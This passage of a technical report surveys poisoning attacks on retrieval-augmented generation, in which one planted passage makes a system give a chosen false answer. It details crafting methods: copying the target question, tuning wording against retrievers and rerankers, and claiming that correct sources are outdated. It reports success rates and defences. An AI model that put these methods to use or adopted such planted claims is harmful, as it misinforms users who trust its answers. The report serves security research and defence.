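# Single-document poisoning attacks on retrieval-augmented generation

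## How one planted passage can change an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives a question along with passages fetched from a document collection. Developers adopted it because a model alone has no information newer than its training data and tends to fill gaps with invented facts. Search engines that write a summary above their results use RAG, as do many company chatbots. But anyone who can add text to the collection may be able to get a false statement into the passages the model receives.

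In a single-document poisoning attack, an attacker adds one passage for each targeted question, written so that the system gives a false answer the attacker has chosen. The attack leaves the model's parameters unchanged and alters only the material the model receives when someone asks the question. Conventional data poisoning instead tampers with training data, which changes what a model learns.

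### From question to answer

A RAG system has three components: the document collection, or corpus; a retriever, which searches it; and the language model. Suppose a local-history website runs such a system, and a visitor asks in what year the Merrow Point lighthouse opened. (The lighthouse is invented. Its opening year, for present purposes, is 1874.)

The system first retrieves. An encoder turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The retriever holds an embedding for every passage in the corpus and scores each passage *T* against the question *Q*:

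S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages, which may be the same, and Sim measures the closeness of the two embeddings, usually by their dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. The retriever returns the *k* passages with the highest scores, called the top-k. Most experiments on this attack use a *k* of 5. If the five best passages about the lighthouse score 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.66, the retriever returns those five. The score measures how close a passage is to the question, and this step does not check whether the passage is true.

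The system then puts the question and the five passages in a prompt and has the model generate an answer. A typical prompt, used in the *PoisonedRAG* experiments (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), tells the model to give a short answer based on the passages and to say it doesn't know if they don't contain one. Two of the lighthouse passages give the year 1874, the other three deal with shipwrecks and the keeper's cottage, and the model answers "1874".

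Now an attacker adds a passage stating that the lighthouse opened in 1901. If it scores 0.76, it takes third place and pushes out the passage that scored 0.66, so the model receives four of the old passages and the new one. The new passage only had to beat the fifth-best score, not be the closest match in the corpus. The visitor then reads "1874" or "1901", depending on how the model resolves the conflict.

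### What the attacker can and cannot do

The passage about 1901 is a planted passage, the visitor's question is the target question, and "1901" is the target answer. In *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows the target question in advance and can append one document per target question to a corpus that the victim's system later indexes. The attacker cannot delete or edit existing documents, or change the retriever, the model or the user's question.

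Most experiments also use a black-box setting, in which the attacker can neither inspect the retriever nor send it trial queries. Zou and colleagues also tested a white-box setting, in which the attacker has the retriever's parameters. This is realistic for some products, such as NVIDIA's RAG framework ChatRTX, which uses a publicly downloadable retriever by default.

An attacker might get a passage into the corpus by editing Wikipedia, publishing a web page that a crawler will pick up, or, as an insider, adding a file to a company's private collection. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Lu and colleagues leave open whether any particular deployment grants the write access their attack needs. The success rates in this literature therefore apply only once the passage is in the corpus, and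 these experiments do not measure the chance of getting it there and keeping it there.

Some attacks also require the attacker to know the correct answer, because the planted passage mentions it in order to contradict it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, assume that the attacker knows it and suggest that the attacker could ask the system the question beforehand. This is hard to reconcile with their assumption that the attacker cannot query the model. The inconsistency matters little, though, because the test questions have short factual answers that an attacker could look up elsewhere, and the attacker in *ToxicRAG* gets a reference answer from a separate language model.

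### Two conditions for success

For the attack to work, two things must happen in order. The planted passage must be among the top-k for the target question (the retrieval condition). The model, having received it, must then give the target answer (the adoption condition). The chance of success is the product of the two:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted | retrieved)

If a planted passage reaches the top five results for 90 of 100 target questions, and the model adopts the false answer in 60% of those 90 cases, the attack succeeds on 54 questions (0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54). The attack fails when the passage isn't retrieved, however persuasive its wording, and when the model keeps the correct answer despite retrieving the passage.

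Researchers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of target questions for which the system gives the target answer under the study's scoring rule. The product closely approximates this rate but doesn't match it exactly, because a model sometimes produces the target answer without the attacker's help. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, checked for this by first running their questions on a clean corpus. On one benchmark, HotpotQA, 17 of 100 answers from Llama-3-8B already contained the attacker's target string. Lu and colleagues count a success only if the answer from the clean corpus had not already given the target.

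The division into retrieval and adoption comes from Zou and colleagues, and *InceptionRAG* (2026), a later attack paper, describes it as the standard framework for research in this area. Zou and colleagues' version of the second condition, the "generation condition", is met if the model gives the target answer when the planted passage is the only passage in the prompt. They reason that such a passage is more likely to succeed when other passages are present too. The adoption condition is stricter because the model must give the target answer with everything else the retriever returned also in the prompt. The two conditions are nearly equivalent when planted passages fill the whole prompt, but a single planted passage among five can meet the generation condition and still fail the adoption condition.

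### PoisonedRAG and the usual benchmarks

*PoisonedRAG* is the starting point for almost all later work, including the attacks that use a single passage. Zou and colleagues build each planted passage from two parts. The first, about 30 words long, states the falsehood as fact. GPT-4 writes this text, and the researchers test whether it produces the false answer when it is the only context for the question. They regenerate it if it doesn't, and on average this took between one and three attempts. The second part is there to get the passage retrieved. In the black-box setting it is a copy of the target question, and in the white-box setting an optimisation procedure adjusts its words to bring the whole passage's embedding closer to the question's.

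They tested the attack on three question-answering benchmarks that nearly every later study has reused:

- Natural Questions pairs factual questions, such as who wrote the theme for *Mission: Impossible*, with a corpus of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia.
- HotpotQA, with 5,233,329 Wikipedia passages, consists of "multi-hop" questions, which require a system to combine facts from more than one place.
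- MS MARCO has a corpus of 8,841,823 passages from web documents that Microsoft's Bing search engine gathered.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) drew 100 questions with short, definite answers from each of three benchmarks: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. They had GPT-4 propose a wrong answer to each question, then planted five passages per question. The version of their paper presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025 reports black-box attack success rates (ASR) of 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO, using Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model and Contriever, a widely used open retriever. Without an attack, the same system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly, in the same order.

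An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the target string. This somewhat overstated the success rate for certain models. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, the rate was 97% by this rule but 92% when the researchers read the answers themselves. In one case, GPT-4 named the false composer of a musical as the composer "in an alternate universe", then named the real one, and the answer still counted as a success.

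For comparison, the researchers ran several weaker attacks, each with five passages that met only one condition. On Natural Questions, passages containing only the target question filled all five places, but the attack success rate (ASR) was 3%. Passages of near-random characters, optimised to attract the retriever, had an ASR of 1%. The researchers also used a technique borrowed from jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules) to optimise strings that would make a language model produce the target answer. The retriever returned none of these strings, and the ASR was 2%.

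The 97% result comes from a test in which the attacker planted five passages per question and the retriever returned five. On average, 96% of the returned passages were planted, so the model was answering from a prompt that contained almost nothing except the attacker's text. The result shows that a retriever will pick a handful of planted passages out of millions, and that a model will repeat what they state when the prompt contains little else. It leaves open what a model does when most of the passages in the prompt were not planted.

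### What "single" counts

The poison budget is the number of passages planted per target question. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) surveys attacks with budgets from several documents per question down to one, and a "single-document" attack has a budget of one. Because the budget is per question, a test with 100 target questions adds 100 planted passages to the corpus. Each unit that the retriever returns, often a short extract, counts as one passage, so a long planted web page that a system cuts into several extracts would exceed a budget of one.

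Studies differ in how many planted passages they add to the corpus at once. Dahal and Xiong worked with groups of ten questions, so a budget of one planted passage per question put ten in the corpus at a time. Lu and colleagues put all 100 into one small shared corpus. For Natural Questions, they indexed only the 115 to 127 passages that the benchmark marks as relevant to the chosen questions, instead of the full 2.68 million, so planted passages made up nearly half of what the retriever could return.

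A question's own planted passage can fill at most one of the top five places, or 20%. In the Natural Questions runs of *ToxicRAG*, planted passages filled 47% of the top five on average, so more than half of them had been written for other questions. These passages supported other false answers, so they did not repeat the claim under test, but they took places that clean passages would have filled in a larger corpus. On MS MARCO, where Lu and colleagues indexed 9,139 clean passages, the share was 14%. Two studies can therefore both report a budget of one planted passage per question even though their models receive quite different numbers of planted passages.

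In this report, "single-document" means that the attacker plants only one document. *InceptionRAG* uses "single-document injection" differently, to mean that each planted document contains the entire false answer rather than a part of it. By that definition, *PoisonedRAG* is a single-document attack even when it plants five passages per question.

### Neighbouring attacks

Of the other attacks that add text to a corpus, prompt injection is the closest. The added text tells the model what to output and need not assert anything, whereas a planted passage of the kind discussed here makes a claim about the world, such as that a lighthouse opened in 1901. Prompt injection in its original form also assumes that the text will reach the model, so it does not account for retrieval. When Zou and colleagues adapted it to RAG by including the target question in the instruction, it reached an attack success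 rate (ASR) of 62% on Natural Questions, compared with 97% for false claims with the same budget.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 attacks in three categories. Targeted poisoning aims to produce a particular false answer to a particular question, while denial of service aims to produce a refusal such as "I don't know". A refusal is easier to notice than a false answer and misinforms nobody, but it can make a system useless on the chosen subject. Trigger-based attacks make the system refuse any question that contains a certain word or phrase, such as a company's name. The attacker does not need to know the questions in advance but, in all three examples tested, does need access to the retriever's parameters. A single-passage attacker, by contrast, knows the exact question but usually cannot inspect the retriever.

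### Why one passage looks too weak

When the prompt has room for five passages and one is planted, up to four others may support the correct answer. The attacker cannot remove this rival evidence, except for the one passage that the planted passage pushes out of the top five.

The worst case for the attacker is that the planted passage competes with four relevant clean passages, which seems to be rare. Zhang, Chen and colleagues took 50 questions from Natural Questions, retrieved five passages for each from a clean corpus, and had GPT-4o-mini judge how many were relevant or implied the correct answer. Only a few questions had four such passages, and most had fewer than three. The other passages in the top five are typically on the right subject but don't answer the question, like the lighthouse passages about shipwrecks. The small corpora in *ToxicRAG* contain even fewer relevant clean passages,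 roughly one per question for Natural Questions and two for HotpotQA.

The other obstacle is the model's internal knowledge, meaning what it can answer from training alone. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that models favour answers that recur across several retrieved documents and answers that agree with their internal knowledge. In its example, the correct answer to a question is Kosovo, and an attacker plants a document that substitutes Nagorno-Karabakh. The attack fails because several retrieved documents mention Kosovo and the model had learned the same fact in training. The two obstacles reinforce each other when a fact is well known, but the model may have no internal knowledge of an obscure one, such as the opening year of a minor lighthouse. The attacker then has only the rival evidence to overcome.

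Both obstacles appeared in Zou and colleagues' failed attacks, even with five planted passages per question. When asked who wrote the carol "What Child Is This?", GPT-4 received a planted passage naming John Newton and a clean one naming William Chatterton Dix, and correctly answered Dix. In another case, GPT-3.5 was asked to name a chemical ion. The planted text mentioned the real name, acetate, while claiming that the ion now had a different one. GPT-3.5 still answered "acetate", even though every retrieved passage was the attacker's.

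An attacker need not fill most of the prompt with planted passages. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues cut *PoisonedRAG* to one passage per question, black-box success ranged from 52% to 83% across three benchmarks and four OpenAI models. These results suggest that their own conclusion, that an attack such as *PoisonedRAG* works only when its passages outnumber the correct ones, is too strong. The results do not refute it outright, because some of those questions will have had only one correct passage in the top five, or none.

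## Matching the question closely enough to be retrieved

An attacker who plants five passages for a question can still succeed if several of them miss the top five, but a single-passage attack fails if its one passage misses. If each passage had a 60% chance of retrieval, independent of the others, at least one of five would be retrieved 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99).

Passages written for the same question tend to miss for the same reasons, so their chances of being retrieved are not independent. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tested one planted passage per question and then three. The single passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions, and at least one of the three did so for 94.3%, compared with the 99.6% expected if the chances were independent. Extra passages therefore help less than independence would predict, and an attacker with only one has good reason to work on its wording.

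### Copying the question

The simplest method, which black-box PoisonedRAG uses, is to put the target question itself at the start of the planted passage. No text is closer to a question than the question, so this raises the passage's score whichever retriever the system uses. Zou and colleagues write the two parts of such a passage as

P = S ⊕ I

where *I* is the false claim, *S* is the text that attracts the retriever, and ⊕ joins the two. *S* has to raise the score without weakening the effect of *I*.

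A small calculation shows why copying the question works. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but these invented ones have three. Suppose the question about the opening year of the Merrow Point lighthouse has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). The attacker's false claim, which gives the year 1901 in the middle of some remarks on harbour trade, has the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity is the sum of the products:

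0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48

The fifth-best clean passage scores 0.66, so the retriever leaves the claim out. The attacker then puts the question, which is about ten words long, in front of the claim, which is about thirty. Many encoders form a passage's embedding by pooling the representations of its words, so a weighted average of one quarter question and three quarters claim is a fair approximation of the combined passage's embedding. The result is (0.65, 0.15, 0.6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.68 with the question and moves the passage into fifth place.

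| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| False claim alone | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.48 |
| Question + false claim | (0.65, 0.15, 0.6) | 0.68 |
| Off-topic text alone | (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 |
| Question + off-topic text | (0.2, 0.15, 0.75) | 0.32 |

In the last two rows, thirty words unrelated to lighthouses replace the claim. Copying the question still raises the score, but not enough for the document to be retrieved.

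The same pattern appears in the experiments in *One Shot Dominance*, which compares PoisonedRAG with HijackRAG. HijackRAG follows the copied question with generic prompt-hijacking text and an instruction to print the target answer, while PoisonedRAG follows it with a claim about the question's subject. With one passage per question, HijackRAG's passages reached the top five results for 81% of questions on MS MARCO and 87% on Natural Questions, compared with 93% and 97% for PoisonedRAG. Both reached 100% on HotpotQA.

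Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the CorruptRAG attack, also tested single passages, using 100 questions per benchmark, the full corpora and the Contriever retriever. PoisonedRAG's passages, which copy the question, reached the top five for 99% of questions on Natural Questions, 100% on HotpotQA and 97% on MS MARCO. Both versions of CorruptRAG also copy the question. CorruptRAG-AS adds template sentences filled in with the answers, and CorruptRAG-AK has a language model rewrite those sentences as connected prose. Retrieval rates for the two versions ranged from 95% to 100%.

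These rates changed little when the researchers varied the set-up. On Natural Questions, moving the copied question from the start of the passage to the end left retrieval at 98% for both versions, which fits the idea that word order has a limited effect when encoders pool words. Two other retrievers returned the passages for 98% to 100% of questions. The largest drop came from scoring by cosine similarity instead of dot product, which cut retrieval of CorruptRAG-AS on MS MARCO from 95% to 88%.

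### Tuning the wording to a known retriever

An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can calculate which wording changes would raise the similarity score. The usual procedure is to estimate how replacing each word or word fragment would change the score, make a promising replacement, and repeat. White-box PoisonedRAG applies this procedure to *S* alone.

Tuning a passage with white-box access to the retriever barely improves retrieval on the usual benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found that white-box PoisonedRAG passages reached the top five for 100%, 100% and 98% of questions on three benchmarks, at most one percentage point better than copying the question. Across those benchmarks and four OpenAI models, the white-box version had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the black-box version in nine of twelve comparisons. With GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA, the ASR was 66% for the white-box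 version and 83% for the black-box version. Tuned wording can be garbled, which may make the model less likely to follow the passage, although the experiment did not isolate the cause.

Tuning matters more when the rest of the text is unrelated to the question. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues studied prompt injection, where the planted text is an instruction that could accompany any question. They added one such text per question to 11 corpora. On its own, the instruction never reached the top five results, and copying the question into it helped only modestly. Adding a short fragment found by automated search, usually five to ten tokens (words or parts of words), made retrieval near-perfect on seven of the corpora. Their attacker doesn't need the retriever's parameters but must be able to send texts to its embedding model and see the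 results, which the usual black-box setting doesn't allow.

Chang and colleagues found no visible relation between corpus size and the attack's success. A corpus of 8.8 million documents gave no more protection than one of 36,000. Competition from clean documents did matter, which they measured as the score of the fifth-best clean document. On MS MARCO, this score reached 0.82 among questions where the attack failed, compared with an average of 0.75 where it succeeded. In the lighthouse example, the planted passage has to beat 0.66, and adding a million passages about other subjects would not change that threshold.

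A passage tuned against one retriever is also less likely to be retrieved by others. Qian tuned passages against Contriever and tested them on five other retrieval systems, two of them built on commercial embedding models. The share of questions with the planted passage in the top ten fell from 84.6% on Contriever to an average of 64.7% on the others.

### Covering the question in ordinary prose

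A question copied into an encyclopedia article looks out of place, and a filter can search for it. *One Shot Dominance* introduces AuthChain, an attack that keeps the poisoned passage close to the question without repeating it.

AuthChain first has a language model break the question into its intent (what the user wants to know), its entities, and the relations between them. For "In what year did the Merrow Point lighthouse open?", the intent is an opening year and the main entity is the lighthouse. A harder question, such as "In what year did the lighthouse designed by the architect of Carrow town hall open?", adds the architect and the town hall as entities, and a relation linking the architect to both buildings. The model drafts a passage that addresses the intent and gives the target answer. AuthChain then uses a second prompt to check that every entity and relation appears, and a third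 to fill any gaps. This took 1.3 rounds on average.

A clean passage often covers only part of a multi-hop question. If the question is about a lighthouse, one article may give the architect's name and another the opening year. A planted passage that covers every part can therefore score well against real articles without repeating any of the question's phrasing.

The finished passages, which also attribute the claim to an authority, reached Contriever's top five for 98% of questions on HotpotQA, 91% on MS MARCO and 94% on Natural Questions. PoisonedRAG reached 100%, 93% and 97% in the same tests, so using natural prose lowered the rate by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The passages are retrieved mostly because they cover the question. Passages that did so without appealing to authority reached 99%, 89% and 93%, while passages with only the appeal to authority reached 68% on MS MARCO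 and 65% on Natural Questions.

### Similar retrieval, very different success

If nearly every attack gets its passage into the top five, retrieval cannot explain why some succeed far more often than others. The table shows results from Zhang and colleagues for Natural Questions, with one planted passage per question. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and also judged whether each one gave the target answer. The last column divides the attack success rate (ASR) by the retrieval rate, which roughly estimates how often the model gave the false answer once it had received the passage.

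| Attack | In the top five | ASR | Estimated adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tuned only to attract the retriever | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 99% | 69% | 70% |
| Prompt injection with copied question | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 98% | 97% | 99% |

The text that was always retrieved almost never changed the answer, and its attack success rate was at most 10% for any model or benchmark. Prompt injection had the lowest retrieval rate of the four but still outperformed PoisonedRAG by a wide margin.

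*One Shot Dominance*, which counts an attack as successful when the answer contains the target string, reports an even sharper contrast. With GPT-4o on MS MARCO, PoisonedRAG passages reached the top five for 93% of questions but succeeded on 25%. AuthChain passages reached the top five for 91% and succeeded on 84%.

On these benchmarks, strong attacks differ from weak ones mainly in how often the model adopts the poisoned document's answer, and rarely in how often the document is retrieved. But the test conditions favor the attacker, because the user asks the question in exactly the words the attacker prepared for and the retriever's top five results go straight to the model.

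### When the user words the question differently

A visitor might ask "When was Merrow Point's lighthouse first lit?" instead of the question the attacker copied. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by having GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question before retrieval.

On Natural Questions, the ASR of CorruptRAG-AS fell from 97% to 91% and that of CorruptRAG-AK from 95% to 90%. Retrieval did not fall at all, so the small loss came from adoption. HotpotQA showed even less change. On MS MARCO the effect was much larger:

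| Attack on MS MARCO | In the top five: original → rephrased | ASR: original → rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 97% → 80% | 69% → 54% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 95% → 82% | 92% → 74% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 99% → 88% | 96% → 79% |

Weaker retrieval accounts for most of the drop in ASR. If the model had kept adopting CorruptRAG-AS at the original rate, weaker retrieval alone would have lowered the ASR by about 13 of the 18 points it lost. MS MARCO may differ partly because its questions are short. According to Chang and colleagues, they average 6 words, compared with 9.2 on Natural Questions and 17.6 on HotpotQA, so changing a word or two alters more of the question.

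AuthChain passages do not copy the question's wording, and rephrasing the question reduced their attack success rate (ASR) only slightly. Across six models, ASR fell by 2 to 6 points on MS MARCO and by 0 to 4 on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA, it rose for four of the six models. The gap between AuthChain and CorruptRAG is only approximate because the two studies used different rephrasings and scoring rules, but it is consistent with the designs of the two methods.

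Qian used a harder test that counted an attack as successful only if the model kept endorsing the false answer across three rephrasings of the question. With Llama-2-7B-Chat on Natural Questions, the ASR fell from 57.5% to 38.9%. Qian examined 200 of the cases in which the false answer did not persist and attributed 43.5% of them to a change in the retrieved passages. In most of the others, the model hedged or followed competing passages.

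### Adding a reranker

Many production systems search in two stages. A retriever fetches a large set of candidate passages, then a second model, the reranker, rescores them and passes only the best few to the language model. The retriever encodes the question and each passage separately, which makes it fast enough to search millions of passages. The reranker processes the question and each candidate together, which is slower but lets it assess whether the passage as a whole is a sensible match.

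Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested earlier attacks against such a system. Contriever fetched 100 candidates and the reranker kept five. The researchers planted five passages per question, not one, and used 500 questions from each benchmark. They counted a success if the first sentence of the answer contained the target string. These are the attack success rates on Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B, for two rerankers, MiniLM and ELECTRA:

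| Attack, five passages per question | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| False passage without copied question | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |

With the MiniLM reranker, CorruptRAG-AS went from the strongest attack to nearly useless because its passages were rarely retrieved. They filled 93% of the five retrieved places without a reranker and about 1% with MiniLM. A single such passage would have had roughly a 1% chance of reaching the model. The plain false passage, which had never relied on a copied question, lost the least effectiveness.

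For this defence, however, Yang and colleagues first trained the rerankers on 1,000 further questions from the same benchmarks, using only harmless passages. They also appended the target question to every candidate before reranking, so that a passage that already contained it no longer stood out. The results combine these measures and do not show how much each contributed. Qian's test suggests that a reranker alone may be less effective, at least against fluent text. Adding one reduced the share of questions with the planted passage in the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%, and the ASR from 57.5% to 46.8%.

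Yang and colleagues then designed an attack for systems with rerankers. Its black-box version keeps the copied question but follows it with a coherent, confident paragraph on the question's subject. A white-box version also changes about 1% of the characters, chosen to most improve the reranker's score. Against MiniLM on Natural Questions, with five passages and Llama-3-8B, the black-box version had an ASR of 63.0% and the white-box version 72.2%. On MS MARCO, the rates were lower, at 40.6% and 53.0%.

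With one planted passage, the white-box version succeeded on 58.6% of questions from Natural Questions and 31.6% from MS MARCO. Both rates are higher than PoisonedRAG's against the same reranker with five passages. A single passage can therefore survive reranking, but this result required access to the reranker's parameters.

### Searching a larger corpus

A bigger collection may contain more passages that compete for the top places. Qian tested this by planting one passage for each of 3,452 questions from Natural Questions and increasing the corpus from 100,000 to 21 million passages, about the size of the full Wikipedia collection often used in retrieval research.

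The attacker starts with the clean passage that the retriever already ranks first for the question. They use the retriever's parameters to adjust the passage's wording, within a limit on how unnatural the text may become, and then add a sentence containing the false claim. When Qian added the claim without first adjusting the passage, only 38.2% of the resulting passages reached the top ten, compared with 84.6% after adjustment. An embedding represents the whole passage, so adding one sentence can push even the top-ranked passage out of the top ten.

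| Corpus size | In the top ten | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 1 million | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 10 million | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| 21 million | 74.2% | 41.5% |

Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the answers, and GPT-4 judged whether they endorsed the target. For corpora of 5 million passages or more, the figures come from a sample of 1,500 questions. The retrieval rates use a looser criterion than those in most other studies, counting the top ten results instead of the top five. In the 361,000-passage corpus, the planted passage reached the top five for 76.8% of questions.

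The steady decline is compatible with Chang and colleagues' finding that corpus size did not matter. They compared collections on different subjects, whereas Qian kept adding Wikipedia passages to a single collection, and some of the new passages would have been relevant to the same questions.

The absolute rates are harder to reconcile with other work. When Qian ran PoisonedRAG with one passage per question, the passage reached the top ten for only 78.6% of Natural Questions and 73.4% of MS MARCO questions. Zhang and colleagues and *One Shot Dominance* both report that the same attack reached the top five at least 93% of the time. Qian reimplemented the attack with synthetic target answers and tested thousands of questions, compared with 100 per benchmark in the other two studies. These differences may explain part of the gap. The trend within Qian's experiment is therefore more informative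 than its exact rates.

The attack success rate fell by 18.3 percentage points between the smallest and largest corpora, while the share of planted passages that ranked in the top ten fell by 12.2 points. Qian suggests that a larger corpus supplies more legitimate passages alongside the planted one, which makes the model less likely to give the false answer even when the planted passage is retrieved.

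## Claiming that other sources are wrong or outdated

A planted passage that reaches the top five results appears in the prompt alongside any retrieved evidence for the correct answer. A PoisonedRAG passage states the false answer without mentioning that evidence, so the model has to choose between contradictory statements. CorruptRAG, introduced in 2025, adds a claim that the evidence for the correct answer is out of date.

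### How the passage explains away rival evidence

Zhang and colleagues assemble a CorruptRAG passage from three parts:

P = Q ⊕ R ⊕ N

*Q* is a copy of the target question, which gets the passage retrieved. *R* mentions the correct answer and claims that the many sources giving it are outdated and wrong. *N* adds that the newest data support the target answer. In the lighthouse example, the passage would repeat the visitor's question, state that many old sources wrongly give 1874, and then state that recent data support 1901.

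The model also receives two clean passages that give 1874. They would outnumber a single passage that simply claimed 1901. But the CorruptRAG passage states that sources giving 1874 are outdated, which makes both clean passages look outdated and would do the same to a third.

Suppose an ideal reader starts out undecided between 1874 and 1901, then reads two ordinary sources that both say 1874. If 1874 is right, the chance that both say so is, for example, 90%. If 1901 is right and nothing accounts for the error, the chance that both say 1874 is perhaps 5%. The two sources then make 1874 eighteen times as likely as 1901 (0.90 ÷ 0.05). But a reader who believes that old sources repeat an outdated date would see about a 90% chance of both saying 1874 even if 1901 is right. The ratio drops to 1, and the two sources are no longer evidence for either year. These figures are invented, and a language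 model may not weigh evidence in this way, but they show why a claim that other sources are outdated can be more effective than another assertion of the false answer.

The same claim also bears on the model's internal knowledge, because whatever the model learned in training came from older sources too.

Calling other sources outdated can work even when the claim makes no sense. A lighthouse's opening year cannot go out of date, although a record of it can turn out to be mistaken. Uruguay hosted and won the first football World Cup, but in one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o-mini gave Brazil as the answer after receiving a passage that called the correct answer outdated.

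### The rewritten version

The last sentence of the CorruptRAG-AS template gives the target answer without mentioning the subject, so only the copied question shows what the answer refers to. In CorruptRAG-AK, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the template text in about 30 words and names the subject. Because a model may correct the falsehood while rewriting it, the attacker then has a model answer the question from the rewritten text alone. If the model doesn't give the target answer, the attacker requests another rewrite, up to a limit of five attempts. The published examples are grammatical sentences about the subject that stay close to the template's wording, but they would look out of place in an encyclopedia.

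Zhang and colleagues also wanted the rewritten version to affect related questions, such as whether the lighthouse was already open in 1890. They tested paraphrases of the target questions but not related questions like this one.

### Results with one passage per question

The table gives the ASR on Natural Questions in the main test, averaged over ten runs. The figure in brackets is the estimated adoption rate (ASR divided by retrieval rate).

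| Answering model | PoisonedRAG, black-box | CorruptRAG-AS | CorruptRAG-AK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 54% (55%) | 90% (92%) | 94% (96%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% (70%) | 97% (99%) | 95% (97%) |
| GPT-4o | 52% (53%) | 89% (91%) | 85% (87%) |
| GPT-4-turbo | 58% (59%) | 94% (96%) | 93% (95%) |

With GPT-4o-mini, CorruptRAG-AS had an attack success rate 28 percentage points higher than PoisonedRAG's. The retriever returned PoisonedRAG's passages slightly more often (99% versus 98%), so the whole gain comes from the model adopting CorruptRAG-AS's claims more often after retrieval. Both attacks copy the question, so they differ mainly in how they word their claims.

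On the other two benchmarks, the two CorruptRAG versions succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions, compared with 55% to 83% for PoisonedRAG.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer contained the target answer. They checked this scoring by hand on MS MARCO, using answers also written by GPT-4o-mini. Both methods gave CorruptRAG-AS a success rate of 92%. PoisonedRAG's success rate was 69% by GPT-4o-mini's scoring and 73% by hand, so the gap between the attacks was 19 points by hand instead of 23. With string matching, the gap would have been 31 points, because it missed many of PoisonedRAG's successes.

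### Which parts of the wording matter

Zhang and colleagues then varied the passages, using GPT-4o-mini as the answering model. They moved the question to the end, reversed the two claims, and deleted one key word at a time ("outdated", "incorrect", "latest" or "correct"). The last column gives the range of ASRs across the four deletions.

| Benchmark and version | Original | Question last | Claims reversed | One word deleted |
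|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, AS | 97% | 78% | 88% | 91–94% |
| Natural Questions, AK | 95% | 87% | 92% | 94–97% |
| HotpotQA, AS | 98% | 85% | 94% | 96–99% |
| HotpotQA, AK | 97% | 87% | 97% | 96–99% |
| MS MARCO, AS | 92% | 75% | 82% | 90–93% |
| MS MARCO, AK | 96% | 96% | 97% | 93–96% |

Moving the question to the end lowered the attack success rate (ASR) the most, and worse retrieval was not the cause. On MS MARCO, the template version's ASR fell by 17 points although its retrieval rose from 95% to 99%. The template relies on the question to supply the subject of its claims, which may be why its ASR fell more than the rewritten version's on every benchmark. The copied question therefore makes the model more likely to adopt the document's answer, in addition to helping the document get retrieved.

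The template version lost 4 to 10 points when the target answer came before the dismissal of other sources instead of after it. Weaker retrieval explains about a third of the loss on Natural Questions and more than half on MS MARCO. The rewritten version's score hardly changed.

No single word was essential. Deleting "outdated" lowered the template's ASR by 2 to 5 points, depending on the benchmark, but the passage still contained a statement that the rival answer is incorrect and an appeal to the latest data. None of these variants removed the whole claim about other sources, so they do not measure how much that claim contributes to the ASR.

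A related attack provides that measurement. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, use a passage of up to 100 words that gives the target answer, names the correct answer as a common misconception, and offers a reason for the supposed mistake. They then removed or altered one element at a time. These are the ASRs on Natural Questions, averaged over four models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-flash) and scored by string matching:

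| Version of the passage | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Full passage | 79.0% |
| Denial cut to a single sentence | 75.8% |
| Denial that does not name the correct answer | 70.8% |
| Denial moved to the end | 65.0% |
| No denial, only the target answer asserted | 58.5% |

Removing the denial also lowered the attack's score by 12.6 points on HotpotQA and 18.2 on MS MARCO. On average, naming the correct answer helped the attack, even though it might remind the model of that answer, as in the failed PoisonedRAG attack where GPT-3.5 still answered "acetate". Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a denial works better when it rejects the exact answer the model would otherwise give.

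### An independent test with rival evidence present

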